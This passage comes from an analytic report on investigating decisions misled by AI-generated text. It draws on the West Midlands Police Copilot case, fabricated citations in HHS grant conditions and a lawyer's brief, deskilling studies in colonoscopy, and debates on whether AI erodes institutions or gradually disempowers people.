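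| Inspectorate | Interview staff, compare documents | Its role excludes investigating individuals' conduct |
| IOPC | Investigate individuals, decide who has a case to answer | It examines the officers' conduct and cannot remake the ban |
| Internal auditors | Test the force's controls | They did no audit work on this incident |

The auditors' omission is surprising. Joyce (2026), in *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26*, took account of the outside investigations and still concluded that the force's controls were generally working. Joyce also names poor record keeping as a common root cause of the weaknesses auditors found across the force.

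Each institution could also point to another. The commissioner told MPs that accountability for the ban lay with the advisory group. In Birmingham City Council's *Statement regarding Home Affairs Committee report* (2026), the council's leader welcomed the finding that the police were the "key drivers", but accepted that the council had work to do too. According to Vaz's *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police*, the Home Secretary told MPs that the final decision on the police recommendation was the chief constable's. These statements are compatible, since they describe different steps, but anyone who wanted a single answer about the false match would have had to put them together.

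### Consequences so far

Guildford retired in January 2026, days after the Home Secretary said she had no confidence in him. He received £57,800 on leaving, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026).

In August 2026 the IOPC announced it was investigating five people. It saw an indication that Guildford, one senior officer and one staff member may have committed gross misconduct. Two other senior officers are under investigation for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation has proved nothing against any of the five, and the IOPC says its notices don't necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

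Three of the five are police officers, and a fourth, Guildford, is a former officer. An inquiry into all five is better than one that stops at the person who typed the prompt, who would then be the moral crumple zone. It is not yet known whether the eventual penalties will be spread in the same way.

The Jewish Chronicle reported that Guildford's temporary replacement, Scott Green, told a public meeting he had turned Copilot off until the force had guidelines and better oversight. In December 2026, 13 months after the match, the chief constable apologised for the events around the ban when a Jewish representative body met at Aston Villa's ground (Sugarman, 2026, *Board of Deputies holds plenary at Villa Park*).

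Microsoft has faced no reported penalty. None of the five forums supervises the company, and their published findings do not bind it. One police force stopped using Copilot, at least for a time. By contrast, Australia's employment department could recover part of Deloitte's fee because it had a contract for the report itself.

### When a court finds that the sources don't exist

None of the Birmingham forums could suspend the ban. A court can sometimes do that, and it may not need to know whether AI was involved.

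In July 2026 Hennepin County in Minnesota and three other plaintiffs sued the US Department of Health and Human Services over new conditions for teen pregnancy prevention grants. The department wanted every grantee to teach "body literacy", roughly an understanding of how a healthy body works, and it cited seven articles in support. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers looked them up. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) sets out what she found:

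- Two of the articles appeared to be entirely invented.
- Three named real authors but the wrong journals. The authors had published similar titles elsewhere, and those articles did not support the department's claims. One was about infection rates among adults with several partners, whereas the department had cited it on adolescents' decisions about sex.
- The plaintiffs did not challenge the other two.

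On 19 August the judge temporarily blocked the policy. He wrote in his opinion that such references are "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". That describes a pattern and is not a finding that the department used AI, and nobody has published a prompt or log that would prove it did. *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) bars the department from implementing the policy and does not mention AI. The headline of Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* therefore overstates the ruling.

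The judge could leave the question open because US administrative law requires an agency to give adequate reasons for its policies. He called the changes "likely arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a policy that fails this requirement. An invented study can't justify a policy, whether a person or an AI invented it. Court review is therefore useful when an institution has kept no logs, because the plaintiffs only have to show that the stated reasons are inadequate.

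It is harder to say how much the citations influenced the department. Officials may have chosen body literacy for other reasons and looked for studies afterwards, much as the police may have done with Amsterdam. The legal case also did not depend on the citations alone. By law, three quarters of the money goes to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, and the department conceded in its notice that there was a "near absence" of body literacy standards nationwide.

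The injunction lasts until a final ruling, and the judge granted only part of what the plaintiffs asked for. According to K-12 Dive, he did not reinstate the grants that the department had already terminated, because of doubts about the court's jurisdiction.

As with the Deloitte report, checking the citations could expose invented sources but not a relevant study that the department had left out.

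### Disciplining the person who signed

Professional discipline is simpler because the profession has already settled who is accountable. Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer in North Carolina, filed a brief after using generative AI that contained invented quotations and misstated what courts had decided. Derence Fivehouse, who was suing the government, found the discrepancies and reported them to the court, according to FindLaw.

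The court's order in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) holds the lawyer responsible for the authorities he cites "regardless of how they came to appear in the brief", so the court didn't have to establish why the model had invented the quotations. *Court Finds Federal Prosecutor Filed Brief Containing Fabricated Quotes* (2026) reports that the court also ordered the leaders of the lawyer's office to explain why the office should not share responsibility.

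The office dismissed Renfer on 11 March 2026, and the judge publicly reprimanded him, according to Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors*. Klemchuk's *More Than a Fine* adds that the head of the office told its lawyers to personally check every quotation against a valid source and sent them all to two professional conduct courses.

Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026) describes two anonymous case summaries that the Justice Department's ethics office published in November. In one, which matches Renfer's case, the office found that a lawyer had broken professional rules "knowingly and intentionally", both by relying on AI for a filing with invented quotations and by misleading the court about it. In the other, a lawyer had recklessly uploaded documents to a public AI program in breach of a protective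 order. Both cases went to a unit that can recommend action by state bars, which license lawyers and can take away their right to practise.

Such errors may be getting harder to catch. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a US appeals court's observation that they are now often false quotations or false statements of law. Checking that a case exists does not catch these, so someone has to read the case.

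Although the licensing officer and the police intelligence manager never certified anything to a court, a public body can still borrow one part of the lawyers' approach. It can treat a false account of how a briefing was written as separate from the original mistake and more serious.

### Securing the evidence

When someone notices that AI text has misled the people who made a decision, the institution should first stop the decision from doing further harm, if it can. In the benefits case, that could mean paying the woman's housing support while the office investigates. Then, before asking questions or switching the tool off, the institution should save all the evidence, including the chats, the exact model version, drafts, emails, meeting recordings and handwritten notes. Someone outside the team that made the decision should keep the copies.

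The investigator next traces how the false text spread. It is easiest to start from the false statement and work both backward and forward, listing every document that contains it. The list should give each document's date, its author, the author's source and the people who read it. A use record would supply much of this. If there isn't one, the investigator can search emails and files for distinctive phrases or wrong numbers, which people tend to copy exactly.

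The dates often matter more than the content. In Birmingham, the commanders heard about the false match while they still planned to admit away fans. Investigators can learn more about its influence from that timing than from rereading the report.

Staff will be more open if the person questioning them isn't also deciding whether to dismiss them. An institution should separate fact-finding from discipline where the law allows, and refer suspected misconduct to someone else. A disciplinary investigation can also delay others from learning what happened. Green declined to discuss the force's AI use in detail because the IOPC was investigating, and the public still doesn't know what anyone asked Copilot about Amsterdam.

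### Asking what would have been decided otherwise

The investigator can now remove every claim that came from the AI output, put back corrected versions of the ones that were partly right, and add what the output left out. The investigator can then check whether the corrected file still supports the decision.

The people who made the decision are poorly placed to judge whether the AI's memo changed it, since they have a reason to say they would have done the same anyway. It is better to give the corrected file to several people who haven't seen the case. Suppose the benefits office sends the woman's file, with the hospital letter included and the memo removed, to six officers in another county. If five of them grant the claim, the memo very probably changed the outcome. If all six refuse, there may be another ground for refusal, and the office should check that the original decision relied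 on it.

If an institution requires proof that the outcome would have been different before it reopens a decision, missing records count against the person affected, who had no control over them. It seems fairer to reopen a decision whenever the outcome could reasonably have been different. This test would still screen out many stray errors. A wrong date in the licensing memo, for example, wouldn't justify reopening the decision unless it affected how the panel saw the incidents.

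### Retaking the decision

The way the Birmingham group reconsidered its ban shows what to avoid. The force that had recommended the ban wrote the new report, a week after the Prime Minister had publicly called the ban wrong. The officers had strong reason to defend their advice. Their report contained more inaccuracies than the letter of 10 October, and the committee said the police had an opportunity to "further harden their evidence".

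A new decision therefore needs a new file, prepared from original documents by someone who didn't write the first briefing. The new decision-makers should not see the old AI text or recommendation until they have formed a view. The person affected should be able to see and correct the file. In Birmingham, preparing a new file might have meant asking police in other cities where Maccabi had recently played. Cooke found that the force had not done this.

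What an institution can correct also depends on timing. On 24 October the group still had 13 days before the match. After the match, no finding could allow supporters to attend it. (The club had in any case chosen not to take up its tickets.) When it is too late to retake a decision, the institution can still correct its records, so that nobody relies on the false text again, and offer an apology or compensation.

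### Other decisions built on the same text

False text usually spreads beyond one document. An officer told inspectors that the force had drawn its main media messages from the report of 24 October, and senior officers repeated claims from Copilot when they gave evidence to MPs. The report, the media messages and the evidence each needed a separate correction.

An investigator should also look for decisions that share the cause of the error without sharing any wording. In the benefits case, the consultancy's instruction to put grounds for refusal first went to the model with every file. Suppose the office produced 900 memos under that instruction and refused 300 of the claims. Rereading a refused file takes an hour, so checking them all would take

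300 × 1 = 300 hours

or seven and a half weeks for one officer working 40 hours a week. If one refusal in ten turned on a missing document, she would find 30 people who had wrongly lost their housing support.

The office might prefer to check a sample of 60 files, which would take a week and a half and probably turn up about six of the people wrongly refused. This would be a sensible way to find out whether there is a problem. If there is, the office needs to check the other 240 files too, because an estimate that another 24 people were wrongly refused doesn't identify them. It should start with claimants who are still without support.

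### Telling those affected

The woman with the hospital letter appealed, but many claimants don't, often because they assume the office was right. They can't challenge an omission in a memo they don't know about, so the office has to contact them. Its letter should say what the AI text got wrong or left out, whether the office has changed its decision, and how to dispute the outcome. If the deadline for appeals has passed, the office should extend it where it has the power to.

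Any court, committee or auditor that relied on the false text also needs a correction, and shouldn't have to wait for the investigation to finish. Guildford wrote to MPs three days after he learned about Copilot's role. That was reasonably quick, but people inside his force had already known for some time and hadn't told him before he testified.

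## Detecting damage to the institution itself

The benefits office can correct its wrongful refusals only if some of its officers can still read a forty-page file and recognise a bad decision. The file must also contain the hospital's letter, not just a summary that omits it. Years of AI advice that nobody has to explain could gradually weaken both the officers' skill and the office's records. The loss would not be visible in any single decision, and each investigation by the same office might find less than the one before.

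### Losing the skill to judge the output

An officer who reads memos instead of files gets less practice at reading files, and a recruit who joins after the tool arrives may never get any. Some of the best evidence on whether this matters comes from hospitals, where performance is much easier to measure. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some clinics use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

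Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the result. Workload may be one such factor, because the centres performed far more colonoscopies in the months after they introduced AI.

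A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures in three phases. It measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
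| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure to AI were 0.69 times the earlier odds. In Norway, the plausible range for the corresponding ratio was 0.79 to 1.34 for the less experienced doctors and 0.76 to 1.12 for the experienced ones. Both ranges exclude 0.69, so the Norwegian trial is fairly good evidence against a lasting loss of that size, although the two studies counted different growths. The evidence is weaker for the less experienced doctors because three of the seven performed 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase, and the group gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

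The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. An office that keeps using its memo tool is more like the Polish hospitals.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) treats the Polish result as a signal that needs more testing, and also cites a randomised trial in which similar software raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital using such software could therefore detect more adenomas overall even if its doctors became somewhat worse at finding them unaided. The benefits office can't assume a similar net gain, because its officer is there to catch what the model misses, and the office loses that safeguard if she loses the ability to do so.

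Knowing a subject may not be enough to judge a model's advice about it. Sánchez reviews a trial of open-ended diagnosis in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The doctors with access apparently set aside a lot of good advice.

### The same model in many offices

Suppose three councils each wrongly refuse 10% of sound applications. If their mistakes are unrelated, someone who applies to all three has a chance of being wrongly refused everywhere of

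0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in 1,000. If all three rely on one model and repeat its mistakes, the chance is one in ten. Each council's own error rate is 10% either way, so none of them would notice the difference from its own figures.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) proved that the overall quality of hiring can fall when all employers adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. The proof relies on certain assumptions and does not show how often this happens.

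Real models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. The researchers used exam questions and a test of screening job applications, so the overlap on licensing files may be different. Still, the result suggests that if an office has a second company's model check the first, the second may miss many of the first one's mistakes.

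Buying a different product may not help either. Relins and Birks point out that a model's tendencies carry over into every tool built on it, including tools that look purpose-built. Two councils with different suppliers could be using the same model without knowing it.

Using AI can also make people's own work more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) gave some writers AI-generated ideas for short stories. Readers rated these stories better on average, but the stories were more alike than those by writers who worked alone. Such similarity matters more on a panel of three councillors, who are supposed to bring different views to a file but may all bring the same one if they first ask the same chatbot about it.

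### Reasons that aren't the real ones

Suppose the officer refuses the woman's claim because of the eleven weeks away, then has a model write the letter, which says that she gave too little evidence of living in the county. She spends her appeal proving that she rents a flat there, and wins, but the tribunal never sees the memo and so never considers the real reason for the refusal. The office then reconsiders her claim, finds the eleven weeks in the memo and refuses her again.

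The officer may believe the reasons they give. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked volunteers which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the photo they had rejected. The volunteers noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had preferred the face in front of them, sometimes citing features that the face they had chosen lacked. The experiment shows that people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in their choice, although a choice between two faces matters much less than a benefits claim, and an officer has a file to consult.

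AI makes such reasons easier to produce and more convincing to read. Relins and Birks conclude that general-purpose models replace explanation with the appearance of explanation. They base this on how the models work and don't measure how many appeals contest the wrong reasons as a result. An office could measure this by comparing the note the officer wrote before opening the memo with the reasons in the final letter. If the two often differ and nothing in the file explains the change, appeals are probably contesting the wrong reasons.

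### Errors that stay on file

Mistakes persisted in institutional files long before chatbots. Jackson Steinkamp and colleagues (2022) examined the patient notes of an American health system and found that half the text repeated earlier notes about the same patient. A wrong allergy copied this way can stay in a patient's record for years. AI can make such errors harder to trace because a model rewords what it summarises. An investigator can find a copied sentence by searching for its wording, but this doesn't work for a false claim that has been paraphrased in each of three summaries.

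Courts have the best-documented cases. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases involving material invented by AI, and it had more than 500 entries by November 2025. Its growth shows that the problem is common, but it can't show how common, because the database includes only cases that somebody noticed and judges now look harder. It also mostly covers filings by lawyers and litigants, and a judge who catches a false citation in a filing keeps it out of the decision.

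Sometimes nobody catches a made-up citation before a court relies on it. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case because the trial judge had relied on two cases that don't exist. A lawyer for one side had apparently drafted the order, and the appeal judges suspected the lawyer had used AI. The order would still stand if the other side hadn't appealed.

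AI text has also entered peer review, the process by which researchers check each other's work. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) estimated that language models had substantially written or altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. In late 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells detection software, classified 21% of the reviews for another large AI conference as entirely AI-written. These figures don't measure whether the reviews got worse. An experiment at an earlier edition of that conference suggests that AI feedback can improve reviews. A model commented on reviewers' drafts, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews.

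### Nobody learns because nobody is asked

An office often improves because someone asks an awkward question. For example, a tribunal asks why the officer ignored page 23, she tells her manager, and the manager has the consultancy reword its instruction. If the tribunal never hears about the memo, only the officer responds to the question, by promising to read more carefully, and the instruction stays the same.

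Staff may report very few of an AI tool's errors. At the Home Office, they reported only seven bad summaries of asylum interviews in four months. If the tool produced 35,000 summaries in that time and 15% were faulty, as checks by the ministry's experts suggest, about 5,250 were faulty and staff reported roughly one in 750. The ministry would have learned almost nothing from complaints without the experts' sample.

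### When people stop trusting correct decisions

If an office finds that 5% of its refusal letters rest on faulty memos but can't tell which ones, the other 95% of refused claimants also have good reason to doubt their letters. Some will appeal against correct decisions, and the office will spend time on those appeals that it could have spent on the incorrect decisions.

People can also exploit doubt about whether a report is true. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians could regain support after a true scandal by falsely calling the story misinformation. This worked for written reports, which institutional decisions mostly rely on, but not for video. After the Copilot affair in the West Midlands, someone who dislikes an accurate police report could dismiss it in the same way, though the experiments covered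 only politicians.

It would be harder to show that AI caused a general decline in trust. Paul Horwitz, a law professor writing in Jotwell, notes that polls have recorded falling trust in institutions year after year, and he thinks people's commitment to institutional roles was weakening before AI arrived. An office that wants to know whether its AI use has reduced trust in it needs trust figures from before it bought the tool.

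### Hartzog and Silbey's argument

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey make a much stronger claim than any of these studies. They call current AI "a death sentence for civic institutions" and blame its design more than its careless use. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as medicine or law, which particular hospitals and courts put into practice.

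An institution works because it has a purpose and a hierarchy of roles, so that people know who answers for what. It also depends on members who pass on expertise and have enough independence to adapt, and on people inside and outside it accepting its rules as legitimate.

Hartzog and Silbey's next premise is that every technology invites some uses and discourages others, as a mug invites lifting. In their view, AI invites people to hand over skilled work, automate choices and deal with a machine instead of a colleague. Handing over work weakens expertise, because experienced staff no longer pass on what they know to their successors. Automating choices removes the points at which someone might object. They give the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch, which was a false alarm. They argue that an AI system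 has nothing at stake and no reason to defy anyone.

One survey cited as evidence that AI also weakens ties between colleagues was about "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. Half of the recipients thought the sender less capable afterwards, and 42% thought the sender less trustworthy.

Their last premises are that safeguards weaken because managers want to save money and staff want to finish quickly, and that institutions then become rigid and lose legitimacy. They argue that institutions can't last in that state.

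The premise about pressure is the easiest to accept, because an office that bought a tool to save time has a strong incentive to reduce checks on its output. The Polish study supports the premise about expertise, but the Norwegian trial counts against it, at least if the claim is that the loss of expertise is inevitable. The survey shows that bad AI output annoys colleagues, but not that it destroys institutions such as hospitals. The argument for the final step, from weakened institutions to dead ones, is theoretical and includes no measurements.

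Their legal examples are also easier than the cases an auditor will usually meet. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a $100,000 tax bill that the government can't explain, and a judge who imposes a long sentence because an unknowable system calculated it. A court can see at once that such decisions lack reasons. The benefits office's letter would give clear reasons, and the court would have to discover that they weren't the real ones.

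### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, are concerned with whole societies and a longer period. They argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments broadly serve human interests today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
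2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems depend on human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
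5. The systems affect each other, so trouble spreads. A company can use economic power to change the law, for example, and then use the law to gain more economic power.
6. If the drift continues far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, which would be an existential catastrophe.

Governments illustrate the second and third steps. A state needs citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and staff its offices, so it has a reason to keep them fairly content. If AI did most of this work and generated most of the tax revenue, that reason would weaken. Laws and procedures might also become too complicated for anyone to follow without AI.

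The AI memo is a small instance of the third step. An official who has to read a claimant's file herself may be moved by it or refuse to sign something she finds unjust, and she has fewer chances to do either when she reads only one page about the claimant. But she still signs, and voters can still replace the county's board. The last two steps are also forecasts that no study of an office could confirm.

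In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. The feedback in them only ever makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight over it, which could make the trend branch or reverse. He still expects the conflict itself to be very disruptive.

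There are small examples of this resistance. One police force turned Copilot off after a scandal, and Dutch civil servants may have become warier of algorithms after the childcare benefits affair. In both cases people reacted because the harm had become public. People don't resist influence they never see, so Jedlička's objection is strongest where institutions disclose and record their use of AI.

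### The case that AI could help

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, says that Hartzog and Silbey implicitly compare AI with institutions as they ought to work. He makes this point in the abstract of his response, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*. Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time", and that removing AI wouldn't necessarily fix them.

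The baseline can be very poor. Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag (2007) compared American immigration judges in the same court. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. The judges presumably gave reasons in each case, but an applicant couldn't have learned from those reasons how much depended on the choice of judge. In Britain, inspectors were satisfied with only about half of sampled asylum decisions even before the Home Office's interview summariser went live. A model that treated similar cases alike would improve on this, unless it decided them all wrongly.

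AI may also help people who now get no help at all. Jotwell quotes Perlman's point that many people with a legal problem must choose between imperfect AI assistance and nothing, because they can't afford a competent lawyer. The same applies to a claimant who uses a chatbot to find the missing hospital letter in her own file. (Perlman disclosed that Claude had helped draft his response, though he says that he conceived nearly all of its points.)

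Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes the most detailed case that AI could improve accountability. Governing complex technology takes experts, but judges, legislators and the public struggle to understand what the experts do. Caputo traces this trap to 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. American law responded by demanding records, reasons and disclosure, and these requirements piled up until they became an obstacle too. A recent change to a single number in an air-quality standard took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page preamble.

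Caputo thinks AI could make such decisions cheaper to understand. It could translate technical material, point out the assumptions on which a conclusion depends and let a court question a huge record. He proposes three legal changes to go with it:

- Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
- A sufficiently important change to a model would count as amending the rule it applies, and would require a new legal process.
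- Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI to set standards, instead of deferring to expertise as such.

The dossier would be very useful to the benefits office because it would show whether anyone had measured how often the tool omits documents. Deferring to an audit is riskier for the claimant, because the audit might correctly find that 97% of memos are complete even though hers lacks the letter. A court that used AI to read the agency's file could miss the letter for the same reason the memo omitted it. Caputo says that his scheme would need testing and safeguards in each field, and he considers AI that could verify the substance of a decision more speculative.

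### What each argument depends on

Hartzog and Silbey's argument holds only if the damage comes from AI's design. If it comes from heavy caseloads and missing records, an institution can fix those and keep the tool. The BCG consultants are evidence against the argument, since the most accurate ones also used GPT-4, but sparingly. Horwitz suggests a version that survives this objection, in which a society should take precautions before the evidence is complete if the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible. That version depends on the harm being irreversible. Doctors may recover any lost skill after a few months without AI, but that can't happen in an office where nobody has ever learned to read a file.

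Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies even if AI makes no mistakes. An error-free AI memo still reduces the need for human judgement, so better accuracy wouldn't answer the argument and might reduce that need faster. The argument depends on AI replacing people widely and on voters, unions, courts and officials failing to react in time.

Perlman's argument depends on AI helping where institutions fail. Greater consistency does not help an office whose decisions were already consistent but slow. Caputo's argument depends on overseers who can tell a good AI explanation from a bad one, and on agencies that report bad test results honestly.

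An individual institution can find out whether its own staff, reasons and records are getting better or worse if it starts measuring early enough, although it can't settle the argument about civilisation.

### Indicators for one institution

These indicators track whether the institution is losing the ability to check memos at all, while the signs of nominal review concern how officers check them now. The warning levels are starting points for an office that makes a few thousand decisions a year, and the office should adjust them once it knows how much its own figures normally vary.

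| Indicator | Baseline | Warning level | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sampled closed cases that officers decide correctly without AI | The same test before the tool arrived | A fall of 10 points | Officers may try harder in a test, and a difficult batch of cases looks like lost skill |
| Appeals per 100 refusals, and the share that succeed | Average of the three years before the tool | Either changes by a third | Fewer successes may mean better decisions, or appeals against the wrong reason |
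| Wording that decision letters share, leaving out standard legal text | Letters from the year before the tool | Twice the baseline | A model can phrase one stock reason in a hundred ways, while a good template makes letters alike |
| Time an outsider needs to trace a claim in a letter to an original document | Twenty letters from before the tool | Twice the baseline, or one claim in 20 with no source | An omission leaves no claim to trace, and a quick search may stop at another summary |
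| Share of one office's errors that another office repeats on the same files | Overlap between officers working without AI | One and a half times the baseline | Some files are hard for everyone |
| Staff reports per 100 faulty memos, estimated from a random sample | The first quarter of use | Fewer than 10 | Reports can rise after training even if the tool is no worse |

The test without AI needs enough cases to mean anything. Suppose ten officers each decide 20 closed cases, and the share they get right falls from 80% one year to 70% the next. The usual 95% margin on that fall is

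1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200 + 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.084

or about 8 points, so a fall of 10 points is probably real. For a single officer with 20 cases each year, the margin is about 27 points, which is far too wide to judge her by. The Norwegian doctors show how much individuals vary. One experienced doctor's detection rate fell from 36% to 28% between the first phase and the last, while the average for the experienced group fell by only about one point.

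An office can misread its appeals if it watches only the success rate. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 refused claimants used to appeal and 30 of them won. A few years later, only 40 appeal and 12 win. The success rate is still 30%, but the office now corrects 12 wrong refusals instead of 30. Its decisions may have improved, or its letters may have become so fluent that fewer people think it worthwhile to object. A second reviewer can find out which by re-deciding a sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

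An office that has used AI for years without measuring anything can still build part of a baseline. It can use old decision letters to assess how similar its reasons used to be and how easily a reader could trace them. It can't find out how its officers would have scored before they used AI, but it can compare officers who trained before AI arrived with those who trained afterwards, adjusting for differences in experience.

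If the scores fall, the simplest remedy is for every officer to decide some live cases from the file alone. Based on the earlier figures, each such case takes ten minutes longer than one with a memo and a proper check, so deciding 50 of every 1,000 cases this way would take about eight extra hours a year. It would also give officers practice and produce new decisions to compare with the memos.
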